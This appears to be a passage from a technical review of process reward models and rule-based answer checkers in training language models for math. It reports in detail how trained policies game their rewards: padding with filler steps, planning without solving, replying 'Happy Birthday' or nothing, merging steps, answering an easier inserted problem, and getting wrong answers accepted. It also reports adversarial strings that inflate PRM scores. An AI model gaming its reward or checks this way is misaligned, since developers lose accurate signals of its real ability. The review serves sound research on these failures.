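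| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The inequality solution that assumed w = x = y = z relied on the same kind of unverified assumption. In that case the assumption led to a wrong answer, so the final-answer check marked the solution wrong.

Miracle steps suggest that the model already has the answer before it reasons. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers in the AIME competition are integers from 0 to 999, so a list of 64 random ones would include the right answer about 6% of the time. The list included the right answer for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw. Mang and colleagues think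 memorisation during pretraining is a likely contributor, but acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions where every right answer from the small model had been flawed, the annotated flaws affected 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Those questions were an unusually hard test, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems.

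A PRM was also weak at detecting flawed solutions that reach the right answer. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B had an F1 of 0.38 on this task, compared with 0.69 for the paper's own grader, which scores a whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem.

### What happens when the reward includes the reasoning

Mang and colleagues then retrained the model with the rubric score as its reward. The share of AIME 2024 problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% with the answer check to 62.6% with the rubric. The share with a right answer, whatever the reasoning, also rose, from about 58% to 84%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

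Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the grader's training examples and judged the final solutions. A manual check found no bias towards the retrained model in its judgements. But the experiment cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from a much stronger model.

PRIME includes a more direct comparison. Its process-aware reward is 1 only if GPT-OSS-120B approves both the answer and the reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for two policies trained with each reward.

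| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer check | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B checks the answer | 37.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B checks the answer and the reasoning | 41.7% | 47.1% |

Checking the reasoning added about four points for each policy, and more than eight on AIME 2024 alone. The exception was SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the larger policy's score fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. Checking final answers with rules did worse than checking them with a language model, which points to the other error that rule-based checks make.

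One PRIME example combines a flawed solution with a faulty check. Asked for the area of a circle of radius 2, a solver uses the circumference formula, 2πr, which happens to give the right value, and writes the answer as "4pi". A rule-based check fails to match this with 4π and rejects it. A developer who cares about reasoning would want this solution rejected, but the check rejected it only because of how the answer was written.

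### Right answers marked wrong

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. The rate was 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder problem set, and one checker rejected 53% of correct answers to general science questions. Typical errors involved equal quantities in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

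Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *TinyV*. They had two language models recheck 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found only one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

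The 14% and the 38.5% are compatible because the first is a share of right answers and the second is a share of rejections. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 solutions and 800 have the right answer. If a check rejects 14% of the right answers and all 200 wrong ones, it makes 312 rejections, of which 112, or 36%, are mistakes.

Formatting can matter even more than these figures suggest. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known answers without changing their meaning, and four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and even a full stop after the answer could cause one. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on half of the cases. These results show how much a check depends on settings that papers seldom report, but they are not error rates on real solutions, because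 models don't produce such variants equally often.

Rules can also be too lenient. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It accepted off-by-one errors only when the correct answer was at least 10,000.

In training, a wrong rejection can penalize a right solution as well as withhold its reward. If GRPO samples eight solutions, four of them right, and the check rejects one of the four, that solution gets an advantage of −0.77, the same as the wrong ones. If only one of the eight is right and the check rejects it, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker found no right solution for 50% of questions, compared with 35% for the language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that repairing the wrong rejections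 raised the result from 51.8 to 54.5.

Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model can increase both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. On 500 MATH-500 solutions, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. One of the 52 gave 0.028672, which equals the answer key's 448/15625. A language model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Huang and colleagues had more success using a language model to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected, which raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3%. However, when they fine-tuned such a model to compare answers more accurately, the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted.

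### When the answer key is wrong

Better matching doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies describes one that created noisy training data from a model's answers that had been marked wrong. Of those answers, 16.4% were right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. They concluded that the published scores substantially understate what frontier models can do.

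A PRM scores a solution without the answer key, so its score can contradict a wrong key. The contradiction deserves more weight when the final-answer check is wrong more often. Suppose the PRM passes 85% of correct solutions and 44% of flawed ones, roughly what the smaller Qwen PRM's results on OlympiadBench imply. If 38.5% of the solutions the check rejects are correct, as in Xu and colleagues' data, then about 55% of the rejected solutions that the PRM passes are correct. If only 5% of the rejected solutions are correct, that figure falls to 9%.

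### Proofs and open-ended work

A final-answer check needs a short answer that the question does not already contain, and proof problems don't have one. If the task is to prove that √2 is irrational, every attempt will end by stating that √2 is irrational, so checking only that line would mean accepting them all.

Problems that ask for all solutions to an equation are only slightly better. In one example from Mang and colleagues, the task is to find every pair of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfies a certain equation. The model tries two simple pairs, which fail. It then writes down the right pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, tests it only for n = 1, and gives an invalid argument that no other pair works. Most of the mathematical work is ruling out other pairs, but an answer check examines only the pair given as the answer.

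Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model to grade whole proofs. Experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The grader had to list the faults in a proof and then give a score s′, and its reward depended on how close this was to the expert's score s:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

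This reward has the same weakness as an answer check. With only three possible scores, the grader could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed. So Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by that model's verdict. The average quality of the grader's analyses, as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The grader's scores stayed equally accurate, so measuring only their accuracy would have missed the improvement.

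They then used the grader's score as the reward for a model that writes proofs. With heavy computation at test time, that model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Human experts assessed the final proofs.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid the need for a learned grader, but errors can still enter when the problem is translated into a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi note that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the original problem. If a translation error makes the statement trivial, Lean will accept a valid proof of it that doesn't solve the original problem.

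Open-ended tasks, such as writing a comforting message to a friend who has lost a job, often have neither a reference answer nor a statement to prove. Developers may instead train a judge to pick the better of two messages and compare its choice with a person's. A judge that guesses will be right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's.

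## Choosing among many solutions by step score

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged, but it can still exploit a PRM's mistakes. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) points out that selection succeeds only if a correct solution outscores every wrong one. It fails if the PRM overrates even one wrong solution by enough, which is more likely when the sample contains many wrong solutions.

### Easy and hard questions

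Suppose a PRM gives its top score to 90% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. On an easy question where half of the policy's solutions are right, 1,000 samples contain 500 of each kind. The PRM gives its top score to 450 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, so about 95% of the top-scored solutions are right.

On a hard question, only 2% of the solutions are right, so 1,000 samples contain 20 right ones and 980 wrong ones. Now 18 right solutions and 49 wrong ones get the top score, and only about 27% of the top-scored solutions are right. In general, if a share p of the solutions is right, the share among those with the top score is

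$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p+0.05(1-p)}$$

which drops below one half when p is below about 5%.

Disagreements with the answer check therefore occur mostly on hard questions. If a developer picks the top-scored solution for each of 100 easy and 100 hard questions, a perfect answer check will reject about 5 of the easy picks and 73 of the hard ones.

Base rates this low do occur. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem and found many math problems for which correct solutions appeared only rarely. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average MATH problem in 27% of attempts but almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The calculation may even overstate how well the PRM performs, because it assumes the same error rates on every question. *Majority of the Bests* notes that reward models are also worse at separating correct from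 incorrect solutions on harder questions.

A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges on MATH-500 and found that at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one changed the accuracy of the selected answers by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced wrong approvals by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

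### What more samples do

If the developer picks at random among the solutions with the top score, the chance of picking a right one from N samples is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

where s is the chance that a sample gets the top score, and a is the chance that it gets the top score and is right. Iyengar proves this formula for samples that are independent given the question. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one sample gets the top score, which approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a/s does not depend on N, and it equals the 95% and 27% calculated above. More samples bring the developer closer to that ceiling but never past it.

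The table applies the formula to the two questions, assuming the developer picks at random when no sample gets the top score.

| Samples | Easy question: pick is right | Hard question: at least one sample is right | Hard question: pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 8 | 94% | 15% | 12% |
| 64 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 256 | 95% | 99% | 27% |

The 256 samples for the hard question almost certainly include a right solution, but the developer still picks a wrong one nearly three times in four. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same limit when developers resample code until it passes unit tests. They found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong submissions were penalized.

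Real PRM scores have many levels, so as N grows, the selected solution tends to score closer to the top of the range. Accuracy then depends on how many of the highest-scoring solutions are correct. Suppose 20% of a policy's solutions are correct, and the PRM ranks them above all wrong solutions except for one in a thousand solutions that is wrong but scores highest of all. Best-of-N picks a correct solution 83% of the time with 8 samples and 94% with 64, but only 37% with 1,000, because 1,000 samples probably include at least one of these top-scoring wrong solutions.

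This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for general reward models, which score the quality of a response. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the "gold" scores. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, used them to pick the best of n responses, and checked the picks against the gold scores. The gold score rose and then fell, following

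$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where d measures how far selection has moved from the policy's ordinary output, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly, from 1.1 at n = 8 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000, a reversal can be invisible in a small test. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

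Random noise alone would only slow the gains. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, quality rises on average by half as much as the score. For quality to fall instead, the errors must get worse towards the top of the score range. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true for very long ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) produced a fall deliberately by making a proxy reward equal to the true reward everywhere except at the highest scores.

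More training data raises the peak gain, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 responses. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Those experiments did not use PRMs. In mathematics, the evidence that accuracy levels off as samples are added is clearer than the evidence that it falls. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy typically levels off beyond several hundred samples. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM beat majority voting by 1.4 points with 8 samples per problem, but Zhang and colleagues found the two methods nearly equal with 64 samples, at 56.1% and 56.3%. At least one of the 64 samples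 was correct on 76.3% of problems. The two tests used different problem sets, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

Choosing a solution by step score can also be less accurate than sampling just one. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and used it to choose among 8 to 128 solutions to MATH-500 problems. This selection improved accuracy for five of the six policies. For the sixth, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the chosen solutions were right 46.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a single sample.

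### Steering the search with step scores

A PRM can also guide a solution while the policy is still writing it. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, the PRM scores each partial solution, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring few. This avoids wasting computation on bad starts, but the search can't recover a good start that it drops because the PRM ranked it too low. If a search has a 95% chance of keeping a correct path at each step, it has only about a 60% chance of keeping that path through ten steps.

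Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared PRM-guided beam search with independently sampling the same number of complete solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right solution. On GSM8K, beam search led by more than 20 points with one solution, but was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32. The table breaks down the difference in coverage on MATH, in points, for one policy, DeepSeekMath 7B.

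| Difficulty level | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The researchers examined the failures of a similar search guided by a model that predicts success. In 77% to 89% of these failures, depending on the setting, the search had generated a workable partial solution and then discarded it.

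Coverage favours independent sampling, however, because it assumes someone can recognise the right solution among the 32. A developer who has to pick one with the same PRM would lose much of that advantage. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* measured the accuracy of the final pick instead, using a Qwen policy and the team's 7-billion-parameter PRM on 23 problem sets. Best-of-8 by last-step score reached 72.7%. Beam search reached about 72%, which was not significantly worse, but it generated many more tokens. Taking the best of 20 candidates at every step gave 71.2%, significantly worse than best-of-8.

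The same study suggests that search gains so little because it has to act on the PRM's early scores, which predict right answers less well than the late scores best-of-N can use. The correlation between the PRM's scores and right answers was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier.

The PRM that Gan and colleagues trained on PRM800K shows a larger gap. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the solutions to MATH-500, best-of-N selection averaged 76.0%, but beam search with the same PRM reached 60% to 62%, below the 65.8% for a single sample. Differences in sampling settings may explain part of this.

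A better PRM can make search worthwhile. Gan and colleagues also trained a PRM on both step labels and answer labels to estimate the chance that each step breaks a valid argument or repairs a broken one. With this PRM, beam search accuracy rose from 76.0% to 79.8% as the number of candidates per partial solution increased from 4 to 12. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) complete the solution from each candidate step before scoring the step, so that the score can account for what follows. They report a gain of 5.6 points in a search with eight candidates per step, but the method requires generating extra text.

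### Best-of-8 and the source of the labels

Best-of-N is also a common test of PRMs, and its results can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the three PRMs they had trained on labels from different sources, choosing among eight solutions per problem. The PRM trained on human labels had been the best of the three at finding wrong steps, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels had been the worst. In this test they ranked in the opposite order, and none of them beat a majority vote.

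| Selection method | All seven problem sets | Minerva Math | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 41.2% | 70.4% |
| PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 65.9% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| PRM, judge labels | 65.3% | 39.0% | 69.7% |
| PRM, human labels | 64.9% | 37.1% | 69.6% |

The team's explanation is that the test rewards PRMs for tolerating wrong steps. Suppose only one of the eight solutions has the right answer, and it contains a wrong step. A PRM that catches the error will probably pick another solution and lose the point, while a PRM that misses it, or that predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer instead of whether its steps are correct, is more likely to earn the point. When a problem has both sound and flawed solutions with the right answer, the test gives no extra credit for choosing a sound one.

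The mechanism is plausible, but these differences are too small to establish it. Monte Carlo labels' one-point lead over human labels comes mostly from Minerva Math, where the lead is 13 of 272 problems. On the other six sets, it is 0.4 points. Another PRM, which the team trained on Monte Carlo labels from *Math-Shepherd*, averaged 64.3%, below the PRM trained on human labels. In a separate experiment, switching from hard to soft Monte Carlo labels on the same data lowered the average from 65.5% to 64.4%, a larger change than the largest gap among the three sources.

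If the tolerance explanation is right, Monte Carlo labels should also help most on hard problems, where the team found that flawed solutions with right answers were more common. Minerva Math, where majority voting was least accurate, fits that prediction. But on OlympiadBench, where majority voting was next least accurate, the PRM trained on human labels was slightly ahead, 44.0% to 43.6%. The results show that a 16-point lead in finding wrong steps gave no visible advantage in picking right answers, but they don't establish that the ranking reversed.

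Comparisons with models trained only on answers are stronger evidence that a model can select solutions well without being good at locating errors. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 69.3% in the best-of-8 test, and the team's ORM of the same size scored 68.9%. On ProcessBench, however, the PRM's F1 score of 78.3 was about twice the ORM's. When Gan and colleagues removed all the step labels from their PRM's training data, its best-of-N accuracy fell by 0.2 points and its ProcessBench score fell by 9.6. Some models, including the Qwen team's released PRMs, are good at both selecting solutions and locating errors.

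A good best-of-N result also does not show that a PRM is safe to train against. In a best-of-8 test, the solutions come from a policy that has not learned from the PRM's scores, so a rare kind of text that the PRM scores too highly will seldom appear among them. Training against the PRM can make such text common. When Gan and colleagues used a PRM trained on PRM800K to select solutions, it raised average accuracy across the six policies from 64.4% to 69.1%. They then trained a policy with an answer check, adding this PRM's scores only on questions where every attempt had failed the check. The policy averaged 59.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 59.2% before training and 63.0% after training with the answer check alone.

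## What models learn when trained on step scores

A policy trained on step scores writes more and more of whatever text the PRM overrates. The kind of text depends partly on the PRM and partly on the aggregation rule that turns its step scores into a reward.

### A different exploit for each aggregation rule

The table uses invented scores to show how a policy could raise its reward under each rule without reasoning any better.

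| Rule | Ordinary solution | Reward | Exploit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, plus 5 for a right answer | Eight steps at 0.95, right answer | 12.6 | The same steps, a wrong answer and 100 filler steps at 0.15 | 22.6 |
| Mean | Three steps at 0.98 and a wrong one at 0.3 | 0.81 | The same four steps and 16 trivial ones at 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | Ten correct steps, the lowest at 0.93 | 0.93 | One empty sentence at 0.99 | 0.99 |
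| Product | Ten correct steps at 0.98 | 0.82 | One empty sentence at 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Last step | Sound working, last line at 0.90 | 0.90 | Flawed working, persuasive last line at 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sum exploit works even though the PRM gives the filler low scores. Any score above zero adds to the total, so 34 filler steps at 0.15 add more than a right answer does. If the PRM scored filler at 0.01, the exploit would still work, but it would take about 500 steps.

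A mean can never exceed the highest step score, so padding gains less, but it can still dilute a mistake. Padding is useless under the minimum, because an extra step either leaves the lowest score unchanged or reduces it. Leaving steps out can raise the minimum but never lower it, so the safest text is a single correct sentence. The product favours short text even more strongly. If only the last step counts, the earlier working can contain anything as long as the ending still scores well.

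Standard reinforcement learning values an action by the total reward expected from that point on, so a developer who uses step scores as rewards is training the model on the sum of those scores, even if that wasn't a deliberate choice.

### Sums and filler

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024, a different team from Gao, Schulman and Hilton), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used the same weights as the first row of the table, 1 for each step score and 5 for a right answer. Their policy and PRM both started from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and they trained the PRM on hard Monte Carlo labels based on eight continuations. They trained the policy with PPO, which predates GRPO and uses a second model to predict future reward instead of comparing solutions within a group.

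One of the resulting solutions answers a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. It opens with steps such as "Establish formula" and "Plug numbers into formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although no formula appears. The steps after that are single words or symbols, with scores from 0.12 to 0.20. The total reward was 146.42, which would take more than 900 of these filler steps if each scored about 0.15.

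The table shows accuracy on MATH for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and for random sampling. The runs lasted five epochs, or five passes through the training questions.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Answer check | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Answer check and step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
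| Answer check and normalised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Answer check and normalised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |

The 11.16% comes from the first epoch because accuracy fell further after that. It is less than half the starting accuracy, so after training the policy could no longer answer some questions it had been able to answer before. Accuracy dropped by only about 2 points with sampling, compared with 14 with greedy decoding. This may be because greedy decoding always picks filler once filler becomes the most likely continuation.

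Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The ORM made no difference, which Gao and colleagues suggest was because the answer check already supplied the information that an ORM predicts.

They also tested the reward directly by editing correct solutions. Adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step from the middle raised the total reward far above the original's. Two common precautions, normalising the reward for length and subtracting a fixed penalty per step, were not reliable, because a solution padded with enough copies of its last sentence still scored higher than the original. Rewards that could not grow with the number of steps avoided the collapse, and the best of these reached 31.44%.

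### Planning without solving

Summing step scores can also teach a policy to avoid the difficult part of a problem. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its training data, a nine-step solution that begins with three planning steps. The PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. The last column adds up the scores from each step to the end. Leaving aside baselines and penalties, this sum determines how training changes the probability of that step.

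| Step | Content | PRM score | Sum from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | planning | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 | planning | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 | planning | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | solving | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | solving | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 | solving | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | solving | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | solving | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | solving | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The update makes every planning step more likely and every solving step less likely. Step 4 scored 0.90, but training discourages it because of later mistakes. After many such updates, the policy learns to plan and then stop.

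Cheng and colleagues show the result on a trigonometry problem that asks for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12. The trained policy wrote seven steps under neat headings. It recommended suitable identities and, in the last step, adding the results to get the final value, but it never calculated anything. A PRM trained to detect false statements has little to penalize in these steps because they only describe a sensible plan.

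Two runs with summed step scores started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One used only the PRM, and the other also used an answer check on a tenth of the problems. Both collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 their average over five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The PRM was trained on human labels from PRM800K and did respectably on ProcessBench, the usual test, where it averaged 57.5, one point above the Qwen team's model trained on the same data.

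### Averages that lengthen solutions, and averages that shorten them

Averaging the step scores does less damage. Ye and colleagues added the mean score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, weighted by 0.8, to the answer reward and trained three policies with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Answer check | Answer check and mean step score |
|---|---|---|---|
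| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% |

Every policy still improved, but by less than with the answer check alone. Responses grew longer and more repetitive as the policies learned to pad their solutions, and entropy fell quickly towards zero. The Llama policy lost the most, about two-thirds of the gain from training. Ye and colleagues point out that this PRM was trained on solutions from the Qwen family, which differ from Llama's.

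*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports the opposite effect on length, with responses becoming shorter and having fewer steps. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with images. One version of the reward added the mean step score to the answer reward, and another gave each step its own score. Both led to lower test accuracy than GRPO with the answer check alone.

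The study traces this to the PRM's labels. In a solution with a wrong answer, the steps after the first error rarely have any chance of leading to a correct one, so the PRM learns to give late steps lower scores in general. The policy then reasons more passively, relying on the given conditions and simple heuristics.

Both outcomes follow from averaging. Adding steps raises the mean if they score above it, and removing steps raises the mean if they score below it. Suppose a solution's five steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, for a mean of 0.79. Adding sixteen trivial steps at 0.98 would raise the mean to about 0.93, while leaving out the last two steps would raise it to 0.88. A policy learns to add steps if the PRM overrates easy ones, or to leave steps out if the PRM underrates late ones.

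In *ScalePRM*, Rahman and colleagues trained a PRM that writes a comment and a mark for each step, followed by a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards combined the two kinds of judgement:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where k of the n steps are marked correct, and y is 1 if the final verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. This looks safe, since a solution with an unfavourable verdict can never earn more than 0.4 and one with a favourable verdict always earns at least 0.6. However, when all the solutions in a GRPO group get the same verdict, only the fraction k/n separates them. Suppose four solutions all fail. Three have 3 correct steps out of 4 and earn 0.30, and the fourth is padded to 19 out of 20 and earns 0.38. The padded one gets an advantage of +1.73 for a difference of only 0.08.

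The policy learned to pad its solutions. At training step 80, it took 19 steps to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. By training step 270, it took 39 steps for the same problem, with separate lines for remarks such as "97 is another number in base b". Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the longer one mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and discards it two lines later. If the PRM marked that line wrong, the penalty would be about 0.01, half the penalty for a wrong line in the 19-step version. This reward design gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

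Another of their designs had the same problem, even though it didn't use an average. It penalized failed solutions only on steps the PRM marked wrong, and credited successful ones only on steps marked correct. A failed solution could therefore go unpenalized if the PRM missed its errors. The PRM found few errors in very long solutions, and the number of steps kept growing throughout training.

### Writing almost nothing

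Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. In one run, the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to give the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

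In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the minimum rule led to the same result, but much later. They recommend this rule over the sum, and a run that used it with only PRM scores stayed stable for over 200 steps. At step 270, the PRM's reward jumped and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had started to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually did this.

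Cheng and colleagues call the problem inevitable with current PRMs, which score each step without information about whether anything follows. An opening sentence is harmless if a solution comes after it, so a PRM that locates errors correctly finds none. But "inevitable" is too strong, because a developer could mark the end of a response in the PRM's input and train it to score an ending without an answer at zero. Even a simple rule that gives no reward to a response without a final answer would block this exploit, although the policy might then learn another.

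A different test had made the same Qwen PRM look robust. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that would raise a PRM's scores when inserted into flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on solutions it had not been optimised for. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average score barely changed, and the Qwen PRM's fell from 0.66 to 0.44. But the search could only add text to a solution, so the wrong step remained and could still set the minimum step score, whereas a policy in training can drop the solution altogether.

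### Persuasive endings

In a second run, Tiwari and colleagues used the small Skywork PRM's score for the last step as the reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions rather than falling silent, and part of the reward gain disappeared when the researchers reworded those solutions.

Neither run is good evidence that training on step scores destroys ability. Tiwari and colleagues don't state the starting accuracy. In the Skywork run, accuracy stayed near zero throughout, so the policy had almost no ability to lose. The Qwen run must have started with some accuracy, but the problem set is so small that a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points. The drop that Gao and colleagues measured on MATH, from 24.90% to 11.16%, is much stronger evidence.

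The choice of problems also made exploits more likely. When a policy almost never solves a problem, training has almost no sound solutions to reinforce, so nearly any increase in reward has to come from wrong ones. The runs still show that a PRM's reward can rise to near its maximum with no improvement in accuracy, and a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

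### Changing what counts as a step

A PRM needs a way to separate steps, usually a blank line or a tag. The policy writes these separators, so it can change its reward by moving them.

Cheng and colleagues found that a policy learned to stop using blank lines, so the PRM treated the entire solution as a single step. This happened when they tried a different baseline, the amount that training subtracts from a response's reward to judge whether it did better than the others in its group. They subtracted the average reward per step once for every step. If two responses both earn 0.8 in total and the average per step is 0.2, a response with four steps is left with 0, while a response with one step keeps 0.6.

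The paper's example asks for the length of the median QM in a triangle with PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32. The correct answer is 30. The policy placed Q at the origin and R at (32, 0), which makes QR 32 instead of 34, and got √545. The PRM could have given that line its own low score if blank lines had separated the steps, but there were none, so it could only give one score to the whole solution.

Rahman and colleagues found the same behaviour with a reward from earlier work, which gives each correct step 1/K in a solution with K steps. A fully correct solution always earns 1 in total, but normalising the step rewards across the whole group favours correct solutions with fewer steps. Take two correct solutions, one with ten steps at 0.1 each and one with a single step at 1.0. The mean over all eleven steps is 0.18. The single step is 0.82 above it, while the ten steps are each 0.08 below it,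 or 0.82 below in total. Training would therefore favour the single-step solution and discourage the other. With no penalty to prevent this, the policy ended up putting whole solutions into one step.

The policy can also change which problem the PRM is grading. When Rahman and colleagues used only the PRM's final verdict as the reward, with no rules about format, the policy learned to add a second, easier problem to its response and solve that one correctly. One question asks how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer is 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the PRM gave the response full marks. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

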